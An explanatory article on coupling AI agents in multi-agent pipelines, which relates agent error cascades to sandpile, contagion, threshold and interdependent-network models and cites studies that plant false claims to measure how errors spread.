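# How tightly to couple AI agents in multi-agent pipelines

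## What does it mean to couple AI agents tightly or loosely?

An AI agent is a language model that takes steps towards a goal, often with tools such as a web search. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents pass their outputs to one another to produce a joint result, such as a piece of software or a financial analysis. Each agent has its own context, which is the text the model reads before it writes, and it can use the other agents' work only if that work is included in its context. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommends splitting a job this way when irrelevant material would otherwise clutter one agent's context, when parts of the job can run in parallel, or when specialized agents do better than a general one. A multi-agent pipeline typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write)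 as a single agent on an equivalent task.

Coupling is how strongly one agent's output affects another's. Engineers call a plant tightly coupled when a problem in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in, and the worry about agents is similar. If one agent gets a figure wrong, an agent downstream may catch the mistake or build on it, but it can do neither if it never receives the first agent's output.

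### Six agents and one report

Suppose six agents have to produce a market report. Four of them search, one each through academic papers, industry reports, patent filings and news. A fifth writes and a sixth checks. (The division among the searchers follows an example in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026).)

In the loosest arrangement, the agents have no links at all. They can't split searching, writing and checking between them, because a writer who never sees the searches has nothing to write from. Instead, each agent researches, writes and checks one chapter alone, and a short program joins the six chapters. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a design of this kind, in which the last step joins the outputs without comparing them.

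In a chain, the papers agent passes its notes to the industry agent, which adds its own and passes the bundle on through the patents agent and the news agent to the writer and finally the checker. This makes five one-way links. In a star, the writer is at the centre and exchanges messages with each of the other five agents, which makes five two-way links. In a full mesh, every agent exchanges messages with every other, so six agents have 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 two-way links.

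A pipeline's topology is the pattern of which agents send to which others. An agent's degree is the number of links it has, and the pipeline's density is the share of possible links that exist.

| Wiring | Links | Density | Degree | Most steps between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0 | 0 | 0 | no path |
| Chain | 5 | 1/3 | 1 at the ends, 2 elsewhere | 5 |
| Star | 5 | 1/3 | 5 at the centre, 1 elsewhere | 2 |
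| Full mesh | 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A chain and a star have the same density, but mistakes spread through them differently. A mistake by the writer can reach five agents at once in the star, but only the checker in the chain. In the chain, a mistake by the papers agent passes through four other agents before it reaches the checker, and any of the four might correct it or make it harder to spot.

Papers also use the same name for different arrangements. In the "chain" in *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026), each agent sees only its predecessor's answer. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent in a "chain" sees all the earlier answers, so six agents have 15 one-way links instead of five. In the "chain" in *COOP²* (2026), agents speak in turn and broadcast to everyone. *Corrupting Ties* uses "mesh" to mean that each agent has three neighbours,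 and treats full connection as a separate condition. Readers therefore need to check how the agents were connected before comparing a finding that chains are fragile, or that meshes are robust, with another.

### What "tight" runs together

Links are the easiest part of coupling to count. Four other things vary more or less independently of them.

Coupling can mean traffic, the volume and frequency of messages. Kim and colleagues compared a star with a hybrid that had all the star's links plus some between the workers. The hybrid sent fewer messages per turn of reasoning (0.24, compared with 0.39 for the star) but took 44 turns per task instead of 28. The extra links therefore made messages less frequent and the work longer, but total traffic stayed at roughly eleven messages per task.

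Coupling also depends on how much context each message carries. Anthropic's guide describes a customer-support system in which one agent looks up an order record of more than 2,000 tokens and passes on a summary of 50 to 100, though it could have passed on the whole record. A short summary can carry fewer stray mistakes, but it also gives the receiver less to check the summary against. This problem compounds in a star, where one searcher's findings must go through the central agent to reach another searcher. Anthropic reports that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

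How readily a receiver accepts a claim is probably the part of coupling that matters most for errors. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats this separately from how agents are connected. A link exists when one agent's output enters another's context. The receiver adopts a claim only if it asserts the claim or relies on it, so that its conclusion would fail without it. An agent that quotes a wrong figure in order to reject it has not adopted it. The adoption probability, β, is the chance that an agent adopts a wrong claim from one neighbour in one round. Xie and colleagues fitted their model to observed spread and estimated β at 0.92 for a chain, 0.67 for a star and 0.37 for a mesh. Agents in the mesh were less likely to adopt the claim from any single neighbour, but they heard it from more neighbours, and nearly all of them adopted it in the end.

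Designers can change how readily an agent accepts another's output without changing the connections between them. In Anthropic's experience, a checker told only to check whether a draft is good will approve whatever it receives, but giving it a list of explicit criteria may prevent this. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) measured how much communication made agents' outputs converge, and traced the effect to the text in each agent's prompt, which designers can control, rather than to a gradual shift over the conversation. The effect also depended on group size, as communication made the outputs of five agents more alike but those of three agents less alike.

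The last aspect of coupling is whether agents wait for each other. Chataigner and colleagues describe a system by three separate items: the graph of links, the schedule that sets which agents respond in each round, and the rule that turns their answers into a final decision. If all the agents in the six-agent mesh answer at once, the first round yields six answers that no other agent has influenced, whereas if they answer one at a time, five of them have read another agent's answer before giving their own. When agents wait for each other, one stalled agent also holds up the rest.

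Two stars can have the same five links and still differ in how tightly their agents are coupled. In one, the searchers run in parallel and each returns a hundred words once, while the writer rejects any figure without a source and carries on if a searcher is late. In the other, the searchers take turns and send their full working after every search, and the writer is instructed to trust them. Most people would rightly call the first star loose and the second tight, but in a study that varied only the number of links, they would count as the same design.

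### Cascades and their tails

A cascade is a chain of failures or wrong outputs set off by one initial failure, and its size is the number of agents affected, counting the first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A procurement agent accepts the forecast, calculates materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at a premium. The production planner receives the inflated forecast next, and if it adopts the figure too, the cascade has size three. Reid and colleagues argue that a human colleague might well have queried the number, whereas an agent typically accepts flawed input as a valid premise.

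Size in this sense counts the agents affected, so the final output can be better or worse than the size suggests. Chataigner and colleagues replaced chosen agents' answers with biased ones and found that the final vote often stayed the same even when other agents changed their answers. In the running example, a cascade of size one can do full damage if the affected agent is the checker, because it is at the end of the chain. Agents can also fail together without a cascade, as when six isolated agents built on the same model all make the same mistake.

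The branching ratio is the average number of new failures that one failure directly causes. Cascades tend to die out when the ratio is below one, but above one they can grow until no agents are left to reach. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured this ratio with six agents, all running grok-4.3. They planted a false claim with one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. The average was 0.667 on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, 1.333 with four neighbours each, and 1.667 when every agent was connected to the other five. In each network, an average of one in three exposed neighbours adopted the claim, so the ratio was the number of neighbours divided by three.

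In a very large network, a steady branching ratio of 0.667 would give cascades with an average size of 1 / (1 − 0.667) = 3, and a ratio of 1.333 could give cascades that grow without limit. Niu and colleagues used only six agents. When they let a subset of the cascades run to the end, an average of one further agent adopted the false claim on the ring, and 1.67 did on each of the denser graphs. Every agent saw a reliability score for its own source and for the neighbour's report, and the model followed the higher score in all 420 decisions. Only two of the six agents had a source that scored lower than the false report, so at most two could adopt the claim. The experiment shows how degree affects the branching ratio, but it gives little evidence of how often a model would adopt a mistake of its own accord.

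An average doesn't show the tail of the distribution, meaning the rare, very large cascades. Imagine two designs for the six agents and start one error in each, 100 times over. The first design splits the agents into three separate pairs, and each agent always copies its partner's mistakes, so every cascade has size two. The second is a full mesh in which the other agents all reject the error 80 times (size one) and all adopt it 20 times (size six). The mesh's average cascade size is (80 × 1 + 20 × 6) / 100 = 2, the same as for the pairs. The first error also directly misleads one other agent on average in both designs. But in the mesh the whole report is wrong one time in five, which never happens with the pairs. A team that can repair two bad chapters but cannot survive a wholly wrong report should therefore choose the pairs, while a team that has to redo the work after any spread should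 prefer the mesh, because it contains the error four times out of five.

It is harder to tell whether real agents produce heavy tails of error. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) analysed more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents, grouping claims that traced back to the same original claim. The sizes they measured followed a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, up to a cutoff. Under such a law, an event ten times as large is only 100 to 1,000 times as rare, so very large events still occur. But these events were cascades of delegation, revision, contradiction and merging, and a large one may represent a lot of useful work, so the finding makes heavy tails of error plausible but does not demonstrate them.

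### Three things "best" can mean

Someone who asks for the best degree of coupling may be asking any of these:

1. Which coupling makes large cascades of error rarest?
2. Which coupling gives the most accurate results?
3. Which couplings meet a reliability target while keeping spread under a limit?

The answers need not agree. The mesh in the last example might well be more accurate over a hundred reports and still have the worse tail. Unlike the other answers, the answer to the third question is a range, and the range can be empty. Niu and colleagues calculate one for 32 agents that each start with a 65% chance of being right and take a majority vote with their neighbours. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Under moderate assumptions about how easily errors pass, it must have fewer than 25 to keep the branching ratio below one, so any number from 16 to 24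 meets both requirements. If the chance that an exposed agent adopts an error doubles, the ceiling drops to 12.5 and no number of neighbours meets both. If that chance halves, even a full mesh does. Nothing in the calculation makes 20 neighbours better than 16, and if anything 16 is preferable because it meets the accuracy target with the least spread of errors. A permitted range in the middle is therefore a weaker finding than an interior optimum, which is a best value between no coupling and full coupling.

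Links between agents carry errors, but they also carry corrections and the information agents need to make them, so an intermediate number of links is plausibly better than none or as many as possible. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), wirings with direct links preserved 96 to 100% of the pieces of information that the test tracked for the model GPT-4.1 mini, while two wirings that relied on relays preserved 50% and 78%. The first few links may therefore mostly help, while later ones mostly repeat information and give mistakes more routes to spread. The sandpile, a physical model, behaves in roughly this way.

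But a moderate density is best only if added links help more than they harm when links are few and harm more than they help when links are many, and nothing guarantees that switch. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) found that three agents were most accurate when fully connected, at 73.25% against 69.00% for a star and 67.17% for a ring. With five agents, full connection came last at 51.58%, against 58.33% for the ring. Chataigner and colleagues found that planted bias changed the most decisions in chains and rings and fewer in denser networks, which favours more links. Niu and colleagues found that the early spread of errors rose with every added link, with no best point in between. They also prove that if each agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its neighbours, so that every new link weakens the old ones, then under their simplest assumptions density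 has no effect on whether a new error starts to multiply.

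## Why does the sandpile model have a best amount of interconnection?

The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the sandpile model in 1987. In this simple system, a steady trickle of grains onto a square lattice produces avalanches of every size. Later researchers moved the model onto networks, where a grain can stand for any load that part of a system carries up to a limit and then passes on, such as power in a grid, patients in a hospital or passengers at an airport. When two sandpile networks are joined by a moderate number of links, each has fewer very large cascades than it would with almost no links or a great many.

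### How the sand moves

Each node can hold one grain fewer than it has neighbours, so a node with three neighbours holds at most two grains. A simulation repeats a short routine:

1. One grain lands on a randomly chosen node.
2. If the node is now over its capacity, it topples, which means that it sends one grain to each of its neighbours.
3. Any neighbour that is now over capacity topples as well, and so on until every node is back within its limit. Only then does the next grain arrive.
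4. Every grain that moves has a small chance, f, of vanishing on the way. Without this loss the network would eventually fill up with sand.

Suppose node Q holds two grains, and its neighbours R, S and T hold two, one and none. A new grain lands on Q, which topples and gives one grain to each neighbour. R now has three grains, so it topples too, returning one grain to Q and sending one to each of its other two neighbours. If neither of those topples, the cascade ends there with a size of two. But S now holds two grains, so the next one it receives will topple it. A small cascade can therefore leave other nodes closer to toppling.

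Sandpile researchers usually measure size in topplings, so a node that topples twice in one cascade counts twice.

### Why each toppling causes one more

A grain topples the node it reaches only if that node is already full. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) starts from simulations in which, after many grains have fallen, a node with k neighbours is about equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1. The node is full in one of these k cases, so an arriving grain topples it with probability 1/k. A toppling node sends out k grains, so each moving grain sets, on average, (1/k) × k = 1 further grain in motion.

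The branching ratio is one, however many neighbours the nodes have. When a grain arrives, a node with thirty neighbours is a tenth as likely to topple as a node with three, but it sends out ten times as many grains if it does.

When the ratio is one, the distribution of cascade sizes has a very heavy tail, and the formula for average size, 1 / (1 − ratio), no longer gives a finite number. In a very large network that loses little sand, the chance of a cascade of size s is proportional to s^(−3/2), so a cascade ten times as large is only about 32 times as rare. In the agent societies that Venkatesh and Cui measured, a cascade ten times as large was 100 to 1,000 times as rare.

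The model reaches this point without tuning. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013) explain why in *A Bottom-Up Model of Self-Organized Criticality on Networks* by comparing the sand gained with the sand lost. Each toppling moves about k grains, and each grain moved vanishes with probability f, so a cascade of s topplings destroys roughly s × k × f grains. If the branching ratio is below one, cascades are small and destroy less sand than arrives. Sand then builds up, more nodes become full and the ratio rises. If the ratio is above one, giant cascades destroy more sand than arrives and the ratio falls. With three neighbours per node and f = 0.01, gains and losses balance at an average of 1 / (3 × 0.01) ≈ 33 topplings per grain dropped. Most cascades are much smaller than that, and a few large ones account for most of the topplings.

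The assumption that every amount of sand is equally likely is wrong in detail. Noël and colleagues simulated a 3-regular network, in which every node has exactly three neighbours, and found that 58% of the nodes were full, rather than the third that the assumption implies. Even so, each toppling causes only about one more, rather than 3 × 0.58 ≈ 1.7, which would make cascades keep growing. One of the three grains goes back to the neighbour that set off the toppling, which has only just emptied. The other two go to the remaining neighbours, and 53% of a full node's neighbours are full themselves, so these grains cause about 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 new topplings.

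The 1/k rule also becomes more accurate as a cascade grows. Turalska, Burghardt and colleagues (2019), in *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks*, followed large cascades round by round and found that the nodes the cascades reached later held close to the even mix of amounts of sand that the rule assumes. The rule has been proved for networks whose links reshuffle much faster than the sand moves. For fixed networks it is an approximation, though it predicts the exponent of the tail correctly.

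### Links between two networks

Brummitt and colleagues took two random 3-regular networks, A and B, and gave each node a link to the other network with probability p. With 1,000 nodes in each network, p = 0.12 gives about 120 links between them. A node with an outside link has four neighbours, so its capacity rises from two grains to three.

The 1/k rule shows what these links do to a cascade in A. A toppling node sends a grain to each of its three neighbours in A. A neighbour with no outside link topples with chance 1/3, and a neighbour with one topples with chance 1/4. At p = 0.12, the average number of new topplings in A is

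3 × (0.88 × 1/3 + 0.12 × 1/4) = 0.88 + 0.09 = 0.97.

The toppling node also has a 12% chance of being linked to a node in B. That node has four neighbours and topples with probability 1/4, so the average number of new topplings in B is 0.12 × 1/4 = 0.03.

For networks in which every node has z inside neighbours, the two averages are 1 − p/(1 + z) and p/(1 + z). They add up to one for any p, so the pair of networks stays on the edge between dying out and growing. Within A, however, the ratio is now below one, and this small difference compounds. If we count only chains of topplings that never leave A, one toppling leads on average to 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05 topplings a hundred steps later. At p = 0.001, which is about one link between the networks, that average is 0.98.

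Brummitt and colleagues derived these averages mathematically, assuming the 1/k rule. The averages can't explain why there is a best value of p, because they never change direction as p rises. The share of the cascade that stays in A keeps falling, reaching 0.75 when every node has an outside link.

Brummitt and colleagues found the best value of p through simulations. They dropped two million grains on the pair of networks and recorded how often a cascade caused more than 500 topplings in A, about half the number of nodes in A. In their 2011 preprint, such cascades were about 70% rarer at p = 0.12 than at p = 0.001, and those that started in A were 80% rarer. Above 0.12, give or take 0.02, they became more common again. This minimum hardly moved when the threshold for a large cascade was set anywhere between 200 and 800 topplings.

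The curve rises again for two reasons. First, B sends more sand into A. When links are few, B mostly absorbs the sand it receives from A, because most cascades are small. As links multiply, that sand returns to A more easily, and B's own large cascades spill over into A more often. The number of large cascades that B causes in A always rises with p. Second, each new link lets the nodes at both ends hold one more grain, so the networks carry more sand on average, and the extra sand leads to larger cascades.

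The best p varies with the setup. In the published paper, the main simulation uses 2,000 nodes per network, counts cascades of more than 1,000 topplings and halves the loss rate to 0.01. The drops are again 70% and 80%, but the minimum is at 0.075, give or take 0.01. With four inside neighbours per node and 1,000 nodes per network, the minimum is at about 0.2. The authors expect the best p to stay above zero even in infinitely large networks, because it seems to depend on the ratio of links between the networks to links within them. This is a conjecture, and their own figures fit it only loosely. When the networks doubled in size, the best number of links rose from about 120 to about 150, which looks closer to a fixed number of links than to a fixed share of nodes, though two sizes are too few to be sure.

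Brummitt and colleagues also could not derive the minimum. Their equations give exact probabilities for small cascades, but computing them is practical only up to about 50 topplings, and the minimum concerns cascades of hundreds or thousands. For a single network, mathematicians find the probabilities of large cascades by combining all the probabilities into one function and studying its singularity, the point where the function breaks down. With two linked networks, the function has no finite singularity, so this method fails.

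Brummitt and colleagues also simulated a single 3-regular network, giving nodes a fourth neighbour inside the same network, again with probability p. The chance of a large cascade hardly changed and had no minimum. The 1/k rule predicts this, since an extra neighbour brings extra capacity and leaves the ratio at one. The sandpile model therefore has a best number of links between two groups that are already well connected internally, but no best density within one group. Applied to a pipeline, it would help decide how many links to put between two teams of agents, but not how densely to connect the agents in one team.

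### Who gains from the links

The minimum is best for someone who cares only about large cascades in one of the two networks. Brummitt and colleagues found that, with 2,000 nodes per network, other values of p are best for other aims.

| Cascades to make rare | Best p |
|---|---|
| 1 to 51 topplings in one network | 0 |
| 100 to 150 topplings in one network | 0 or 1 (the worst value is about 0.05) |
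| 400 to 1,500 topplings in one network | about 0.075 |
| The largest cascades across both networks | as low as possible |

Links can't make cascades of every size rarer. Added sand must eventually leave the system, and it leaves only when it moves, so the average number of topplings per grain has to stay near 1 / (k × f). With f = 0.01, that is about 33 with no links and still about 32.5 at p = 0.075. Because links barely change the total amount of toppling, a network can have fewer very large cascades only if it has more of the smaller ones. Brummitt and colleagues compare this with forest fires, where putting out every small fire lets vegetation build up and makes a large fire more likely.

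Cascades can also spread between the two networks. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2010) reported that sparse links make each network more stable on its own but make cascades that are large in both networks more frequent. An owner protecting one network therefore has reason to add links, while someone trying to avoid losing both at once has reason to remove them. In the 2012 simulations, the largest cascades across the pair kept growing as p increased, so owners who each do what is best for their own network can make the largest cascades in the whole system larger.

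This growth could come from the links themselves or from the capacity they add. To separate the two, Brummitt and colleagues ran a version in which each node, instead of gaining a link, turned one of its three inside links outwards with probability p, so its capacity stayed the same. They compared the largest cascades at p = 0.1 with those of the same rank at p = 0.005. The cascades at the higher p were larger by an average of 204.8 topplings with added links, but only 1.4 with rewired links. The added links had raised the total capacity by about 2,000 × (0.1 − 0.005) = 190 grains, so the extra capacity accounts for nearly all of the growth.

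This test starts from p = 0.005, where about five links already join the networks, so it doesn't cover the step from no links to five. That step matters because two networks with no links can't have a joint cascade. Beyond the first few links, more links seem to harm the whole system only if they also add capacity. A new power line usually adds capacity, but a new message channel between agents may not.

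### When the two networks differ

Real networks are rarely twins. Suppose nodes have z_a inside neighbours in network A and z_b in network B. From their equations, Brummitt and colleagues derived a ratio for the damage that each network inflicts on the other:

(average topplings in B from cascades that start in A) / (average topplings in A from cascades that start in B) = (1 + z_a) / (1 + z_b).

With z_a = 3 and z_b = 4, the ratio is 4/5, so the network with less capacity suffers more from its neighbour than it inflicts. Both averages are infinite in theory because the tail is so heavy, so the ratio compares how fast they grow. A simulation with p = 0.005 gave a ratio of 0.65, so the theory predicts the direction correctly but the size only roughly.

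The two networks also have different best values of p. In simulations, large cascades were rarest at a p of about 0.05 in the lower-capacity network and about 0.3 in the higher-capacity one. At any value in between, the owner of the lower-capacity network would gain from removing links between the two, while the other owner would gain from adding them. The owner of the lower-capacity network could also add capacity to withstand its neighbour's cascades, but this would inflict larger cascades on the neighbour and could lead to an arms race.

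Brummitt and colleagues also ran the sandpile model on the wiring of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which belong to different utilities. One has 439 nodes and the other 504, and eight lines connect them. They ran the model with no connecting lines, the existing eight, and sixteen, placing the extra eight on nodes similar to those that already had one. The largest cascades in the 504-node grid became smaller as lines were added. The largest joint cascades grew by about 28 topplings between eight lines and sixteen, which is a small increase but somewhat more than the 16 grains of capacity the extra lines added.

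The power grid simulations show that the first links protect a network, but not that too many would harm it. With eight connecting lines, about 2% of the nodes in each grid have a line to another grid, and with sixteen the share is still below 4%. In the artificial networks, these shares are well below the best amount of interconnection, so adding links still helps. The sandpile model also leaves out the physical laws that determine where power flows after a line fails, so evidence about real blackouts has to come from other models.

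In the grid simulations, the danger from a neighbouring grid depends on how often trouble starts there. Brummitt and colleagues dropped sand more often on each node of the smaller, 439-node grid than on each node of the larger one, as if the smaller grid were older or more heavily used. With sixteen lines between the grids, the cascades that spilled into the larger grid became as big as its own largest ones once the smaller grid received about 15 times as much sand per node. With eight lines, this took more than 20 times as much. They estimate the actual ratio for this pair at 0.7, but note that other linked grids in the region exceed 15. The extra eight lines could therefore leave an owner with a very unstable neighbour worse off.

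Operators can also change the size of cascades without changing the links. In *Greedy control of cascading failures in interdependent networks*, Turalska and Swami (2020) controlled where each grain landed. With probability μ, the grain goes to a full node and starts a cascade, and otherwise it goes to a node with room to spare. In a single network of 5,000 nodes with four neighbours each, μ = 0.37 reproduces the ordinary sandpile. A higher μ gives many small cascades and few large ones, just as ski resorts set off small avalanches on purpose. A lower μ prevents most cascades, but sand leaves only during cascades, so it piles up until a cascade spreads through nearly the whole network.

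Turalska and Swami then linked two such networks and gave each its own μ. A network that avoided cascades did best when its partner set them off often, because it could unload surplus sand onto the partner, whose cascades were mostly too small to spread back across the links. Turalska and Swami call the first network a parasite and the second its host. The parasite's advantage grew with the number of links, so no intermediate number was best for it.

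That finding depends heavily on how Turalska and Swami scored the outcomes. They gave a network one point for each grain that caused no cascade and deducted ½ × s^(3/4) for a cascade of size s, a formula they chose so that the ordinary sandpile would score best. When they switched to a formula that favours both very low and very high μ, the advice about partners reversed, and every network did best with a partner that set off fewer cascades than it did. The s^(3/4) penalty grows more slowly than the cascade, so a cascade sixteen times as large loses only eight times as many points, even though Turalska and Swami justify their scoring by saying that large cascades do disproportionate damage. An operator who mainly fears very large cascades would need a steeper penalty, and might well reach a different conclusion about both partners and links.

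### When the curve stays flat

The artificial networks that Brummitt and colleagues linked all had nodes with similar numbers of neighbours. Many real networks have hubs, a few nodes with far more neighbours than the rest. Turalska and colleagues (2019) simulated pairs of such networks, with 5,000 nodes each and an average of four neighbours per node. They counted a cascade as large if it caused more than 2,500 topplings in one network. They varied whether the hubs inside each network connected mainly to other hubs or to nodes of any kind, and whether the links between networks joined random pairs of nodes or joined the biggest hub to the biggest hub, the second biggest to the second biggest, and so on.

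When hubs inside each network were connected mainly to other hubs and the links between the networks were random, large cascades followed the familiar curve, becoming rarer at first and then more common again. When the links between the networks joined hubs to hubs instead, large cascades became rarer until p reached about 0.2, and then their frequency stayed flat. When the wiring inside each network did not favor hubs, the frequency also stayed flat beyond about 0.2 to 0.3, however the two networks were linked. Whether too many links cause harm in linked sandpiles therefore depends on which nodes the links join.

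Hubs rarely topple, which helps explain the hub-to-hub case. In a network where hubs are connected mainly to each other, the poorly connected nodes topple often, in small cascades, and a cascade becomes large only if several hubs topple. A random link between networks often ties a hub to a poorly connected node, which topples frequently and keeps passing sand to the hub. A hub-to-hub link avoids this and connects each hub to another hub that can absorb its surplus sand. When nodes inside each network are linked without regard to how well connected they are, well-connected and poorly connected nodes are about equally likely to topple, so it matters little which of them the links between networks join. Beyond a moderate p, such a pair of networks behaves like a single random network, where extra links make little difference.

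Even with hub-to-hub links, there is a trade-off between limiting large cascades in each network and limiting them across the pair. Cascades of more than 5,000 topplings across both networks still became more common as p increased, although beyond p = 0.3 they were rarest with hub-to-hub links between networks whose hubs were also connected mainly to each other. Someone who cares about both kinds of cascade would probably stop adding links at around p = 0.2, because more links would no longer make large cascades rarer in a single network but would still make them more common across the pair. That is also a middle value, but it is a compromise between two aims, since neither kind of cascade has its minimum frequency there.

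These results come from simulations. Turalska and colleagues tested only the sandpile, so the same wiring might not hold back cascades in models where nodes carry no load and fail once enough of their neighbours have failed.

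## Do other models of cascades also favour a middle degree of connection?

Most other models of cascades do not favour a middle degree of connection. In the simplest model of contagion, every extra link adds risk. In a model where a node fails once enough of its neighbours have failed, a middle degree of connection is the most dangerous. In models of banks, the best degree of connection depends on the size of the shock. A model where agents react to each other's news after a delay does favour a middle degree, as the sandpile model does. The models differ mainly in how they assume each additional link affects the node it reaches.

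### Every link as another chance to catch the error

In simple contagion, an agent can pick up a wrong claim from any one neighbour, and what its other neighbours believe makes no difference. Let s_i be the probability that agent i holds the claim in a given round. The agent still holds it in the next round if it held it before and did not drop it, which has probability (1 − δ) × s_i. It can also adopt the claim from a neighbour j, who holds it with probability s_j and passes it on with probability β. While all these probabilities are small, two neighbours rarely pass the claim on in the same round, so their contributions roughly add up:

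new s_i ≈ (1 − δ) × s_i + β × (sum of s_j over i's neighbours).

Xie and colleagues write this for all agents at once as s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)s(t). Here A is the table of links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and I is the table that leaves every s_i as it was. After a few rounds, the risk changes by nearly the same factor each time. That factor is (1 − δ) + βρ(A), where ρ(A), the spectral radius, is the largest eigenvalue of A. An error therefore grows at first if

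βρ(A) > δ.

When every agent has the same number of two-way links, ρ(A) equals that number. For six agents, it is 2 in a ring and 5 in a full mesh (also called a complete graph). If β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the factor for the ring is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so a 1% chance of holding the claim shrinks to about 0.35% after ten rounds. For the full mesh, the factor is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, and the same 1% grows to about 6%.

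Adding a link can never lower ρ(A), so under these assumptions the safest number of links is zero. The risk also depends on how the links are arranged. A star of six agents has one link fewer than the ring but a higher ρ(A), √5 ≈ 2.24, because the centre and the outer agents keep passing the claim back to each other. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the number of links of the best-connected node as an upper limit on ρ(A). A designer can therefore stay within the safe range by keeping β times that number below δ.

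Epidemiologists write the same condition as β/δ > 1/ρ(A). *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) explains that 1/ρ(A) is only a lower bound on the true threshold in the exact random process, so the error fades when β/δ is below 1/ρ(A) and may also fade when it is slightly above. *Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) proves that in two-way networks whose wiring changes over time, the error dies out if it would die out under the riskiest wiring.

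The condition also doesn't show how far an error can spread in a one-way chain. No output returns to its source, so ρ(A) is zero and the formula predicts no lasting growth, but a single error can still reach the last agent.

The rising curve depends on holding β and δ fixed while links are added. If agents gave each neighbour less weight as their neighbours multiplied, or if neighbours also helped them to drop wrong claims, more links would not have to mean more risk. (The β that Xie and colleagues fitted was in fact lower for a mesh than for a chain.)

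### When healthy neighbours protect

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) includes the first of these changes. In its model, a node fails once the failed share of its neighbours reaches a threshold φ, and then stays failed. Each healthy neighbour therefore reduces the effect of the failed ones.

For example, suppose each of six agents fails once at least half of its neighbours have failed. If the agents have no links, a single failure doesn't spread. On a ring, each neighbour of the failed agent has one failed neighbour out of two, so it fails too, and the failure spreads to all six. On a complete graph, each remaining agent has only one failed neighbour out of five, or 20%, so the failure doesn't spread. The ring, which has an intermediate number of links, is therefore the worst of the three. But if three agents fail at the start on the complete graph, each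 of the others has three failed neighbours out of five and fails too.

Watts analysed the large-network version in detail for φ = 0.18. A node with five links fails when one neighbour fails, because 1/5 is more than 0.18. A node with six links needs two failed neighbours, because 1/6 is less than 0.18. A single failure can therefore start a large cascade only by spreading through "vulnerable" nodes, Watts's term for those with at most five links.

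Suppose a failure reaches a node along one of its links. If the node has k links and is vulnerable, it fails and exposes k − 1 others. If it isn't vulnerable, the cascade stops there. Well-connected nodes are easier to reach, since a randomly chosen link leads to a node with k links with a probability proportional to k. Averaging over all nodes gives the branching ratio, counted here in exposed nodes:

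(sum of k × (k − 1) × p_k over k ≤ 5) / z,

where p_k is the share of nodes with k links and z is the average number of links. If links join random pairs of nodes, the ratio works out as z times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is at most 3.

| Average links per node (z) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

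The ratio is above one only between about z = 1 and z = 5.8. Below this band, the network is split into small pieces, so a cascade can't spread far. Above it, most nodes have too many healthy neighbours for one failure to tip them. Watts simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and found global cascades, which reach a large part of the network, in roughly the predicted band.

The risks differ at the two edges of the band. At the lower edge, cascades occur in all sizes, following a power law with exponent 3/2, as in the sandpile. At the upper edge, nearly every failure dies out immediately, but a rare one takes down almost the whole network. This can happen because the vulnerable nodes still form a connected group that runs through the network. If a failure enters that group, the whole group fails. Nodes that a single failed neighbour could not tip then have several failed neighbours, and most of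 them fail too. In one of Watts's tests, with 1,000 nodes and z = 6.14, one trial in 1,000 ended in a global cascade, and the cascades in the rest stayed tiny.

Adding links makes global cascades more frequent in the lower part of the band, but rarer and larger near the upper edge. A team that added links until it stopped seeing cascades could end up just inside the upper edge, where its record of past failures would look like that of a very stable network. To be safe, it would have to go well past the edge. A small team may not be able to do that, because with φ = 0.18 even a complete graph of six agents gives each only five neighbours, which leaves all six vulnerable.

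Watts also found that global cascades occurred over a wider range of connectivity when thresholds varied more between nodes, because a node with a low threshold can be both easy to tip and well connected. The range shrank when the number of links per node varied more, because nodes that are vulnerable due to having few links can pass failures to only a few others.

The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares threshold contagion with simple contagion. Both models have a critical value equal to one divided by the average number of links per node. Simple contagion spreads when infectiousness is above that value, while threshold contagion spreads when the threshold φ is below it. Adding links lowers the critical value, which helps simple contagion spread and hinders threshold contagion, provided the network is already well enough connected for a cascade to travel.

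### When two networks need each other

A failure can also spread because a node needs something that another has stopped supplying. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations that need computers for control and computers that need the stations for electricity. Each node in either network depends on one partner node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

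Suppose that both networks have an average of four random links per node and that 40% of the nodes in A fail:

1. Their partners in B stop too, which leaves 60% of each network.
2. The failures cut some surviving nodes in A off from the main cluster. These nodes stop, along with their partners, and 53% remain.
3. The links in B run differently, so the losses cut off other nodes there. Now 43% remain.
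4. Those losses break up A further, and so on through 39%, 36% and 34%. The decline nearly stalls at around 30%, then speeds up again until the main cluster is gone.

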